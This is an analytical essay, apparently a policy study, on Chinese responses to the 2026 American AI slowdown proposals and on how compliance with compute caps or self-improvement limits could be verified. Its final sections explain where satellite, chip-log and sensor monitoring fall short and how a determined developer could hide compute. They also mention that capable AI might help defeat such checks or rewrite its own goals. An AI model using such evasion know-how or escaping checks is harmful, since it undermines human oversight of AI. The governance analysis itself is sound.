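It is less clear whether Chen Yixin's article was a response to the slowdown calls. Chen heads the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, and he wrote for *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the internet regulator. He accused "certain countries" of using their head start in theory, model design and computing power to keep advanced technology from others in the name of national security. The Insider, a Russian outlet summarizing a Washington Post report, says he linked the slowdown proposal directly to American export controls. But the sentences it quotes are only about restrictions on technology, and the passages translated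 in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* don't mention the proposal either.

The timing also makes it unlikely that Chen's article was a reply. ChinaTalk dates the article to the 12th. *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by The Korea Times, gives the same date, but a later version on KPBS gives the 13th. Beijing is 12 hours ahead of Washington, so an article published in Beijing on the 12th was out by noon that Saturday in Washington. Chen would have had a few hours at most to read 3,800 words and respond. Even if the later date is right, a minister would need unusual speed to draft, clear and publish a major article overnight.

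Chen had probably finished writing before Amodei published anything. If so, the article shows what a senior security official thought of American motives before Amodei gave him any new reason for suspicion. He put the Party's political security first and wanted AI to improve schools, hospitals and care for the elderly. ChinaTalk concludes that China will not hold back a useful technology just because another country fears hypothetical dangers.

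### What the critics argued

Guo Jiakun's answer on Monday the 14th was the mildest. He said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper AI governance and serve nobody, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He asked all parties to promote AI's "open and inclusive development". In these remarks he did not deny that AI is dangerous or rule out a slowdown, so Chinese diplomats could still discuss either at the summit.

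The state newspapers were much harsher. In an editorial on the 13th, Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real purpose was to hold back China's AI, protect an American monopoly and shut China out of global governance. It also warned that excluding China from AI innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control". That warning makes sense only if loss of control is a real danger, so Global Times agreed with Amodei on this point.

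Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, told Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. The two aims are compatible, since a government may hope to negotiate from strength, but the weaker country has little reason to help it gain that advantage. Xiang also read the essay correctly. Amodei wrote openly that he wanted to slow China down, so his plan could be called containment without guessing at hidden motives.

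Other critics thought the motive was money. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, said that Anthropic wanted protection from Chinese models that anyone can download and run cheaply. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, argued that a company whose product might decide the future of civilization becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its value and keeps competitors out. The editors of China Daily accused the companies of trying to slow China's progress, win favorable policies at home and keep investors excited, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

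Many Americans also suspected commercial motives. Global Times quoted the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who thought Amodei's plan would concentrate enormous power in Anthropic. It also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Because this suspicion isn't unique to China, better relations between the two governments would not remove it.

China Daily's editors also objected to who would write the rules. They compared the American companies' plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* reports. But they ended by recommending that China and the United States cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and mentioned the planned talks on AI safety as an opportunity.

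In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser argued that Amodei had undermined his own invitation, because China could hardly be expected to negotiate after he had called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The adviser cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, though the study did not cover political leaders. Politer language might have helped a little, but it would not have resolved Xiang's objection, which was to the restrictions as well as the tone.

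### "No company will actually slow down"

By September 16, American politicians had joined the argument, and Global Times asked more experts about the apparent split between companies that wanted to slow down and officials who refused. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that the experts said both camps wanted to contain China.

Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, said politicians and technology companies saw AI as key to continuing American hegemony. He considered the talk of danger a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, who studies trade at another Chinese institute, said Americans expect others to do to them what they would do to others. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, thought American companies had become nervous as Chinese models improved. "No company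 will actually slow down," he said. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

A call to slow down and a refusal to slow down cannot both be evidence of containment, because an American government would have to do one or the other. A fairer version of the argument is that people on both sides had publicly said they wanted to stay ahead. Johnson feared losing the competitive edge, Bessent wanted to stay ahead of China, and Amodei wanted the largest lead he could get. Under that version, an American's willingness to give up some of the lead would be evidence against containment.

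Ma's prediction was already partly wrong when he made it, because OpenAI had paused some training in August. Anthropic then postponed a training run in November. But both companies chose when to stop and restart, so Ma could reply that they had slowed down only as far as suited them. He also said the slowdown was "unlikely to be real policy", which implies he would regard a real policy differently.

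The experts also attributed American anxiety to China's progress. Qi cites a Stanford report that puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Qian agrees that Americans are anxious but doubts that the measurements explain it, because China is nowhere close to catching up on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used combined score. Her view fits American politicians' behaviour better, since Trump said that the United States was leading China and still refused to slow down.

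### Readers outside the state media

Many Chinese engineers reacted more angrily to Amodei than the foreign ministry did, even though they follow American AI closely and depend less on official opinion than the newspapers do.

The best-known example is Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, who writes kernels, the low-level programs that make calculations run fast on chips. In a personal blog post on 13 September, partly translated by ChinaTalk, Liu said he expects AI to write kernels as well as he does within a year. He continues the work because he thinks other companies would build such models anyway and end his career just the same. He feels he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

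This is close to Amodei's account of why one company can't safely slow down alone. But Liu most feared that a few companies would control the most advanced AI and leave everyone else with feeble versions. He singled out Anthropic and compared its permanent control of such AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, a comparison that ChinaTalk's writer calls abhorrent. His solution was to make powerful models cheap and open to all. An American slowdown would not do that, and he might like it less if the companies kept their best models for internal use while they studied them.

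The post spread widely, and Chinese business media covered it sympathetically. On Zhihu and Xiaohongshu, two sites where Chinese engineers talk, most commenters agreed with Liu, and some dismissed Amodei's warnings as alarmism. One called Anthropic "techno-fascist". Commenters on a viral post are not a fair sample of Chinese engineers, and readers who found Amodei persuasive would have had little to gain from joining in. Still, ChinaTalk's writer thinks the Chinese people in closest contact with American AI researchers are beginning to see only hostility to China in them.

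Many Chinese observers do not expect Americans to mean what they say about ideals. At a machine learning conference in Seoul that summer, ChinaTalk's writer told a Chinese attendee that Amodei wants democracies to lead in AI because he sincerely believes in liberal democracy. The attendee was baffled that Amodei had no other motive. Political analysts in Beijing tend to look for motives in company finances and opinion polls instead. They would give little weight to another heartfelt essay but would notice a law that reduced American companies' market share.

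Global Times itself published some of the more constructive comments. Liu Shaoshan, who had accused AI companies of profiting from fear, also told the paper that long-term risks deserved serious attention and that safety rules should not be entirely zero-sum. He wanted to ensure that "humans retain ultimate control, regardless of who develops" AI. A Chinese official could accept that principle without agreeing that an American company should set the pace.

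### The safety framework and the summit

On the same Monday that Guo answered Amodei, the Standardization Administration of China published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework, which it drafted under the internet regulator's guidance. The framework covers the risks of autonomous agents and the use of frontier models in cyberattacks. It also says that AI is showing a tendency toward "recursive self-improvement", the first of Amodei's two concerns. According to The Straits Times, it calls for vigilance about whether AI's speed and direction might exceed "human anticipation and control".

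Amodei's essay did not cause the national framework, since officials could hardly have drafted it over one weekend. Chinese specialists had evidently developed a similar worry without being persuaded by an American sacrifice. Researcher Gabriel Wagner saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

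If Chinese officials already think that AI might escape human control, the United States doesn't need to give up much to convince them of the danger. It would still have to convince them that a slowdown was not meant to keep China behind, and Amodei had told them in September that this was partly its purpose.

China could also agree about the danger without restraining AI development. Its latest Five-Year Plan makes adopting AI a main development strategy, and local governments attract AI companies with funding and cheaper rent. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told reporters that China regulates AI step by step. It has kept a register of algorithms since 2022, and this year its regulators shifted their focus from AI-generated content to the actions AI systems take. But she thought neither the US nor the Chinese government was ready for a real loss of control.

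At the Washington summit later that month, the two governments announced the AI dialogue and the incident channel, but neither agreed to a slowdown. According to The Insider, The Washington Post had expected this because China was sceptical and Trump himself had rejected the idea. But China did agree to discuss the dangers of AI with the US government, which Chinese newspapers had just accused of using those dangers as a pretext, so the accusations did not reliably predict what China would accept in negotiations.

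### How much the rejection proves

Chinese officials and editors would probably have denounced this essay whatever they thought of binding limits. Imagine two kinds of Chinese official: one dismisses all American restraint, and the other would take a costly limit seriously. Suppose that at first either is equally likely. The dismissive official would denounce Amodei's proposal 99% of the time. The open-minded one might do so 90% of the time, because the proposal was voluntary, came with chip controls and had already been turned down by Trump. After hearing a denunciation, the chance that the official is the dismissive kind is

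0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) = 52%

The numbers are illustrative, but the denunciation would be strong evidence only if open-minded officials had been likely to welcome the proposal.

A law that limited American developers without adding new restrictions on China would take away some of the critics' best arguments. If inspectors were checking and companies faced heavy fines, Ma could not say that nobody would really slow down. Xiang could not complain that the law was meant to widen the American lead if that lead was visibly shrinking. By signing the law, a president would also commit the government, which no company can do.

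Making the slowdown compulsory would not be enough by itself to signal sincerity to China. If Congress had enacted Amodei's whole plan in September, including the chip controls, Ma would have been wrong, but Xiang's criticism would still have applied. It would even have been stronger, because the plan to widen the American lead would have been law instead of one executive's opinion.

Some objections would apply even to a limit without chip controls. Xiao could still suspect a commercial motive if the largest companies had lobbied for the law. China Daily's complaint about the guest list would matter less, because a law that applied only to Americans would not require China to join anything. The complaint would matter again as soon as the United States asked China to adopt the same rules.

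China might also believe in American good faith and still decline to slow down. Lian Jye Su of the research company Omdia told reporters that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies. He called AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing would not jeopardize after spending years narrowing the gap. The September replies therefore suggest that China is unlikely to slow its own developers when Americans ask. They are much weaker evidence about whether China would consider a binding American limit sincere, because the US government had not offered one.

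## What kind of American limit would Chinese analysts take seriously?

On 2 December 2026, two days after Dario Amodei and Sam Altman published their proposals, several senior Chinese AI advisers responded at a forum in Hong Kong. They rejected a general slowdown but discussed which AI systems a government should restrict and who should decide. Their remarks are therefore a better guide than September's denunciations to how people in China might react to an American limit.

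The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore organised the forum. Xie's (2026) Xinhua report, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* ("Experts gather in Hong Kong to discuss global AI governance"), covered the opening speeches but left out the argument over slowing down. The published accounts of that argument seem to be based on a single South China Morning Post article, so they don't confirm one another.

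### The Hong Kong panel

Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as opposing restrictions that hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another". Gao wanted regulators to focus on making AI trustworthy. According to the Free Press Journal, he would restrict only systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

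Gong Ke, who runs an institute that studies China's AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He described AI as an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature. He used civil aviation as his model, since strict safety rules coexist with innovation there, and he wanted companies to be required to report incidents.

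Gong takes AI's dangers seriously. In July he told Global Times that a robot's mistakes could be far worse than a chatbot's, and that balancing AI's growing abilities with human oversight was "our single biggest challenge" (Lin and Chen, in *From digital to embodied intelligence*).

Amodei also compares AI to aircraft, and the comparison allows for stricter measures than the headlines about the forum suggested. An aircraft maker can't sell a new type until a regulator certifies it, and regulators can ground a type already in service. China's regulator was the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after its second crash, in March 2019. So Gong's position leaves room for a government to stop a particular AI system when there is evidence against it, but doesn't support slowing a whole industry because its chief executives are worried.

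Gong also argues that market forces should help set the pace, which is harder to reconcile with Amodei's position. Amodei argues that competition prevents any one company from slowing down safely. Someone who accepts that argument won't expect market forces to produce a safe pace.

Xue Lan, the dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, moderated the panel. He warned that leading AI developers might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set for it. The safeguards in any if-then requirement may therefore come too late. A regulator could leave a safety margin below the dangerous level, or monitor the model continuously. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* ("Chinese experts oppose OpenAI and Anthropic's call to slow AI") reports that Xue preferred stronger monitoring to slowing development.

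Gao was talking about what China should do with its own industry. In the published accounts, none of the three said what an American restriction would prove about American motives. Someone could think that China should not slow down and still be impressed if the United States did.

### Gao's criterion and a limit on self-improvement

The panel spent much of its time on recursive self-improvement, and the Free Press Journal reports that panelists agreed the industry was already dealing with it. Gao's criterion would cover much of what Amodei wants to slow down. If an AI system builds its own successor, the successor may well go beyond anything the engineers designed, and its goals might differ from the ones they chose.

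Gao did not explain how his criterion would apply in particular cases, so the second column of this table is an interpretation.

| What happens | Gao's criterion | Limit on recursive self-improvement | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers train a much larger model themselves | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden above the ceiling |
| An AI system designs and trains a more capable successor almost alone | Probably restricted | Restricted | Allowed below the ceiling |
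| A finished agent rewrites its own goals | Restricted | Allowed, unless it also makes itself more capable | Allowed |
| Engineers use AI to write some of the code for the next model | Allowed | Depends on how much the engineers still do | Allowed below the ceiling |

Gao would probably regard a compute cap as a restriction on progress itself, since it would stop engineers from training a large model even if they controlled every step. He would have much less reason to object to a law against AI systems that build their successors unsupervised.

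Legislators could not simply copy Gao's wording, however, because engineers don't specify a model's abilities the way they specify an aircraft's range. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. Gao's exception would cover the whole industry if read broadly, because almost every frontier model would then exceed its original design. A narrow reading might cover only a system that someone caught editing its own code. A workable law would have to state what people must still do. For example, it might require an engineer to approve the goals and training data of each new model.

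Chinese rules already contain a weaker version of Gao's idea, with caution in place of a prohibition. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes security requirements from China's main cybersecurity standards body, under which companies should "treat with caution" any model that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. China also reviews models before their release, but the rules do not cover later changes, according to *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026). A system that rewrote its own goals after release would therefore escape the review.

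In May, the Chinese government said it was speeding up work on a comprehensive AI law, which could close this gap. If it adopted something like Gao's criterion, Chinese developers would face a restriction close to the one Amodei wants for American developers, although Gao had just rejected Amodei's call to slow down.

A strict limit on AI self-improvement might also be good evidence that the US isn't trying to contain China. Automated research is the most plausible way for the country with more chips to pull away from everyone else, because that country could run more AI researchers at once. A government determined to stay ahead would therefore give up its best chance of a permanent lead by accepting the limit, while one that sincerely feared self-improvement would lose the medical and economic benefits of faster progress but avoid the danger it feared.

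Amodei's waiting period is much weaker than this. Developers could still let AI design its successors if they paused after each large advance. An American government that wanted to pull far ahead of China could accept those pauses and expect to do so somewhat later.

### Scientists who want red lines

Some Chinese scientists have gone much further than Gao. They take part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings where Chinese and Western experts draft joint statements. In 2023 the participants recommended "clear red lines". If an AI system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, including every copy. Developers of the most advanced models would also have to show, "to regulators' satisfaction", during training and before deployment, that their systems would not cross the lines.

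A statement from the dialogues in 2024 warned that unsafe AI might pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". Wasil and Durgin name three major Chinese signatories:

- Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who is a dean at Tsinghua
- Zhang Ya-Qin, who directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research
- Zhang Hongjiang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI

Zhang Ya-Qin has compared AI to nuclear technology and said that, given the choice, it might have been best never to discover uranium and radium.

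An American law that let regulators stop training, as Amodei's fifth principle would, comes close to what the 2023 statement called on governments to do. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill falls short because it would not stop anyone from training.

The 2023 participants also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. If an American developer did this by cutting the compute it uses to build more capable models by a third, its lead would shrink by about 1.9 months, assuming that each halving of compute shortens the lead by 3.3 months. Testing laws would shorten it by only a few days. If Chinese developers made the same commitment, most of the relative loss would disappear. The participants asked this of every leading developer and did not ask the United States to go first.

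MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes that Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. At a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, Zeng said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk. Scientists like Zeng wouldn't need an American sacrifice to convince them of the danger, but it might still help them at home, where they could point out that American companies were making sacrifices too.

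Neither collection of statements shows how common such views are. MIRI, which wants an international agreement to stop superintelligence development, chose quotations that show Chinese willingness to cooperate. Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and they describe the Chinese scholars worried about existential risk as an influential minority. Some of that influence is institutional, since Yao, Zeng and Xue Lan are among the leaders of the association that serves as China's AI safety institute.

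### Security scholars

Scholars of international security would see an American law on AI as one act in a long rivalry. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), said on the sidelines of the US-China Hong Kong Forum in late 2025 that tension between the two countries made effective cooperation on AI governance "logically difficult". He thought military AI and shared global problems might provide common ground, according to The Star's *Why US should adopt ‘Chinese approach’ in AI* (2025).

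Sun explained the difficulty at more length in a Carter Center interview, Li's *The Sun Never Sets on U.S.-China Rivalry w/ Sun Chenghao*. Until the late 2010s, he said, Chinese policymakers tried to avoid strategic conflict because China needed time and access to the world economy. The trade war and the technology restrictions of Trump's first term convinced many of them that competition would last whatever China did. More recently, a belief has grown on the Chinese side that the United States is redesigning globalization to preserve its technological primacy.

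He also described an American "techno-political complex", in which technology companies, investors, industrial policy and security agencies have become closely connected. A tariff can be adjusted fairly quickly, but it is much harder to undo competition that involves export controls, finance and the security agencies at once. A scholar who thinks this way would probably see a limit on developers as a change to one part of the system, and would want to know whether the other parts were changing in the same direction.

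Sun said many of these scholars believe that official strategy documents only partly explain what the United States does under Trump, because the president's instincts and sudden crises can quickly change policy. They would therefore have good reason to discount another speech or White House accord. They could give more weight to a law that burdened American companies every month, provided the administration enforced it.

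Sun summarised the Chinese view of the rivalry as long-term, structural competition that the two governments should still manage. Someone who holds that view can find an American limit useful without trusting the people who passed it. A limit that made an uncontrollable AI system less likely would make China safer even if the United States meant to stay ahead forever. CISS's *Beyond the AI race* similarly calls for talks on safety standards, risk evaluation, crisis communication and confidence-building measures "even amid strategic competition".

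Agreement about the dangers of AI may do little to change opinions about motives. In April 2025 Xiao Qian, who is also at Tsinghua, argued that China and the United States should build trust to deal with the existential risks of AI. In September 2026 she accused Anthropic of seeking protection from cheap Chinese competitors. These positions are consistent, and an American limit that benefited Anthropic would probably not change her view of the company's motives.

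### What Chinese readers learn from the technology press

Most Chinese engineers and investors would learn about an American law from the technology press rather than from scholars. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) presents a study of this coverage that Calvin Duff did during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Duff collected 61 mainland sources that discussed at least one of four Western essays: *Superintelligence Strategy*, *AI 2027*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. All four predict superintelligent AI within a few years.

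Duff found that 85% of the sources took no position on the essay they described. Many summaries were serious and even sympathetic. AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although his essay describes the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat and he is a leading advocate of chip controls. *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay probably each had a total readership of more than a million.

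Only 43% of the sources mentioned the rivalry with China, although it is central to all four essays. The figure for Amodei's essay was 18%, or roughly four articles. A financial news provider published a nearly complete translation but dropped the paragraph that singled out the Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Duff thinks the writers and editors probably made these cuts without instructions from the government, since the original essays are freely available in China.

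Duff concludes that Chinese technology commentators take Western safety concerns seriously. The study supports the weaker claim that many of them report these concerns accurately, because a journalist who summarises an essay without taking a position may agree with it, disagree or have no opinion. The study also didn't survey readers, and it looked at essays rather than laws or other acts of restraint.

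Duff wrote in May that there seemed to be no coherent, state-led account of transformative AI in China. In September the state newspapers came close to supplying one. Opinion on Zhihu, where Duff found the liveliest discussions, also seemed much more hostile to Amodei in September than in January, possibly because few readers in January knew what he wanted to do about China, whereas in September the state newspapers made his proposed restrictions on China the main story. The commenters may also have been different people.

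American legislators who want Chinese engineers to read a limit as a safety measure would do well to leave China out of the text. Chinese editors could then report the whole law. A preamble about beating the Communist Party would tempt the technology press to censor the law and would give Global Times a headline.

### Jeffrey Ding's case against Anthropic's China policy

Some of the same doubts about American motives come from inside the United States. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese writing on AI for his newsletter, ChinAI. In the newsletter post *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he criticised Anthropic's May policy paper, which argued for tighter chip controls and a large American lead.

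Ding was glad that Anthropic wanted to work with China on safety. But he wrote that if that wish was genuine, it was hard to ignore that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation. He was especially concerned about losing a way to verify agreements through the chips themselves. For example, the United States could build monitoring into the chips it sells, but that would not cover Chinese data centres full of Huawei chips. Ding allowed that the controls might still be worthwhile, but he mainly wanted Anthropic to admit that they would harm cooperation.

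He also doubted that a larger American lead would make AI safer, citing a theoretical model of an AI race by Armstrong and colleagues. In one version of the model, where teams keep their progress private, adding competitors makes the race more dangerous when capability is low but less dangerous when it is high. This result is too abstract to show that the United States should let China catch up, but it does show that the claim that a larger lead makes AI safer needs an argument.

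Ding's broadest objection was to Anthropic's claim that the next two years would decide the competition. Amodei had previously expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and the new paper focused on 2028. Ding had studied more than ten earlier technologies and found that they took much longer to change economies and armies. Electricity, for instance, transformed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He argued that if AI takes ten years or more, chip controls look worse, because China will have time to build its own supply chain and escape future controls.

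How much a limit would show about American sincerity depends on how much power a few months' lead in models brings. If it brings little, even an American government that wanted to contain China would lose little by giving it up. A Chinese analyst who agreed with Ding would be more impressed by lasting access to chips. If recursive self-improvement arrives soon, a few months could be worth far more, and giving them up would be much better evidence of sincerity.

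One reader of the newsletter complained that Ding gave too little weight to very rapid progress. Ding had considered it, and pointed to a three-person OpenAI team that was building software entirely with AI and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up bad code. That example is now weaker evidence about AI research, because METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. His point about adoption is more robust, because a hospital or an army can't reorganise as fast as a laboratory can train a model.

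### The conditions Chinese sources state

Chinese officials and scholars have made many requests related to AI, but most are conditions for cooperation or general demands about governance, not tests that an American limit must pass to seem sincere.

| What Chinese sources ask for | Who asks | Could a limit on American developers provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer restrictions on chips and other technology | Xi Jinping, the commerce ministry | No; the government would have to change its export rules |
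| Equal treatment of Chinese companies | Guo Jiakun, by implication | Partly; American companies would face strict rules too, but Chinese ones would still lack chips |
| An equal part in writing the rules | China Daily, CISS | No, though a law that bound only Americans would need it less |
| A central role for the United Nations | Xi Jinping, Gong Ke | No |
| Open models and help for developing countries | Xi Jinping, Gong Ke | No; some limits would make open models rarer |
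| A pace that interested executives do not set | Gong Ke | Yes, if an independent agency sets thresholds on published evidence |
| Restrictions on dangerous systems, not on progress | Gao Wen | Yes, through a limit on self-improvement; no, through a general compute cap |
| Mandatory incident reports with shared definitions | Gong Ke | Yes for the reports; the definitions need negotiation |
| Proof of safety during training | The 2023 dialogue participants | Yes, for American developers |

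A well-written American law could therefore satisfy most of the technical requests but few of the political ones. Gong's request for incident reports would be among the easiest to meet. Congress could require American developers to report incidents to the government, which could pass reports of the serious ones to Beijing. Gong wanted the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each must report. In early December, the status of their incident channel was still unclear.

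The political requests come from China's top leaders. In June, Premier Li Qiang warned of serious consequences if governance failed to keep pace with technology, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. In July, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" of AI. At the same conference he objected to the "overstretching" of national security concerns, as Ng and Chan (2026) reported in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*. A limit that addressed loss of control would answer only the first of Xi's concerns.

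Some of these conditions may be flexible. China says that the United Nations should have the central role, but in July it founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, with 29 founding members. No major Western democracy joined. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes the organisation as running alongside the UN's process rather than within it. If China can work outside the UN when that suits it, it could presumably accept a bilateral agreement with the United States too.

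China's support for open models may be negotiable as well. Xi called open-source AI a "historic opportunity" in July, which seems to rule out Chinese support for any American limit that kept the best models inside companies. But the Asia Society also cites public reporting that Beijing was considering restrictions on exports of its own advanced models. Officials weighing such restrictions could hardly object in principle to American developers holding models back, though they could object to the purpose.

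Relief from chip controls is the hardest condition to replace. The United States could halve its advantage in compute by halving its own developers' compute, or by selling China enough chips to double that of Chinese laboratories. On the Institute for Progress's figures, either would shorten the American lead by about 3.3 months, so a government trying to contain China should dislike them about equally.

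Chinese officials would almost certainly prefer the chips, which their companies could also use in factories and hospitals. Americans who fear AI would prefer the cap, because it would slow the most advanced developers, while the chip sales would speed up their closest rivals. The two governments could therefore want different sacrifices even if they agreed on the size.

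## Could China check the limits, and would they last?

An American limit could meet most of the requests that Chinese analysts have made and still leave them worried that developers might secretly break it or that a later president or Congress might end it.

Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster published a post that many observers took as a statement of Chinese conditions. It wanted the United States to show, before any negotiation over rules, that the rules would bind American companies as firmly as Chinese ones, according to the translation in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

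### What an outsider could see

What China would have to observe depends on what the limit restricts.

| Limit | What China would need to know | What it could see from outside | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | How many operations went into each training run | Large data centres, their rough power use, most chip purchases | What the chips are doing; small or secret clusters |
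| Capability threshold | What the best models can do, including unreleased ones | Released models, which Chinese researchers can test | Models that a developer uses only internally |
| Waiting period | When training ended, and what researchers then used the model for | Release dates | Almost everything that matters |

Large data centres are the easiest of these things to find. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too big for the building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find facilities above this size, unless someone deliberately hides them. That conclusion relies on a single study, in which an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a hotel's,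 and a cluster of 100 fits inside a shipping container.

Running continuously, 10,000 H100s would need three days to perform 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), more than nine months for 10²⁶ and about eight years for 10²⁷. A cluster slightly too small for satellites to find could therefore break MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP within days, but would take too long to break Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ for the run to be useful. MIRI's stricter cap would be far better evidence of good faith, but China would find it much harder to check from outside.

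Sales records help fill the gap. Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million may remain unaccounted for after researchers have traced as many of the rest as they can. They cannot rule out a deliberately hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. One with 100,000 could perform 10²⁶ operations in a month.

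However, an American developer would hardly need a hidden building to break the limit. A one-gigawatt campus, the scale the largest companies are now building, could perform 10²⁷ operations in about a month. From above, a data centre training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. A limit on the total size of data centres would be easier to check but would also restrict ordinary services.

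China could even confirm that a compute cap was holding and still misjudge the American lead, because no satellite can see a better algorithm.

Capabilities are harder to observe than chips. Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 could tell a banned Soviet missile from a similar permitted one by measuring the neutrons its warheads gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent, because nobody can measure a system and reliably detect the harm it might do. Chinese researchers could catch a violation if they tested a released model and found it was above the threshold. If they found no such model, they would learn little, because American developers often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

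A waiting period leaves almost no evidence outside the company. Release dates don't show when training ended, and several releases in quick succession may all come from one training run. China would need the company's internal records to check that it had waited.

### Tools for looking inside

The most detailed plan for getting such records is a RAND working paper that had not yet gone through peer review. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in two. Inspectors must confirm that developers are telling the truth about the computing they declare, and that there is no large-scale computing they haven't declared. The paper describes six largely independent ways to do this:

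- security features inside the chips, which would log what each chip does
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

The sensors would help inspectors check whether a developer had declared all its computing. The developer would declare its training runs, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen pieces of them on a cluster they trust to see whether they get the same results. They would then use the power readings to estimate how much computing the data centre did in total. Suppose the readings imply 10²⁶ operations in a month, but the declared runs account for only 6 × 10²⁵. The developer would have to explain the other 4 × 10²⁵, which is enough to train GPT-4 twice.

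Baker and colleagues think that governments could eventually verify compliance with confidence, but they give no date. They expect that a determined cheat could get around the methods based on chips and sensors until research advances substantially. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assesses 20 mechanisms and similarly finds that those a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips and mathematical proof of what a developer trained, still require research and development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that very capable AI might help someone defeat the checks.

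China would also have trouble trusting any check built into the chips, because American companies design most of the chips that American developers use. Chinese officials would believe a log from an Nvidia chip only if their own engineers had examined the design and confirmed that the factory had followed it. Koopmanschap and Barten don't address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

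The methods that rely on people need much less preparation, and they probably work better in the United States than they would in China. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support deliberate pacing of automated AI development. A developer that broke a compute cap would need many people to keep quiet, probably including some who had signed. Whistleblowers could also go to American journalists, courts and congressional committees. But if nothing leaked, Chinese analysts could not be sure whether the company was obeying the law or hiding its violations well.

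The simplest check is for a government to cut the power to its AI chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they are off. Barnett describes this as a last resort. It requires no new technology, but it would end the income from existing models, so it suits an emergency pause better than a cap meant to last for years.

### Would METR's work at Anthropic reassure Beijing?

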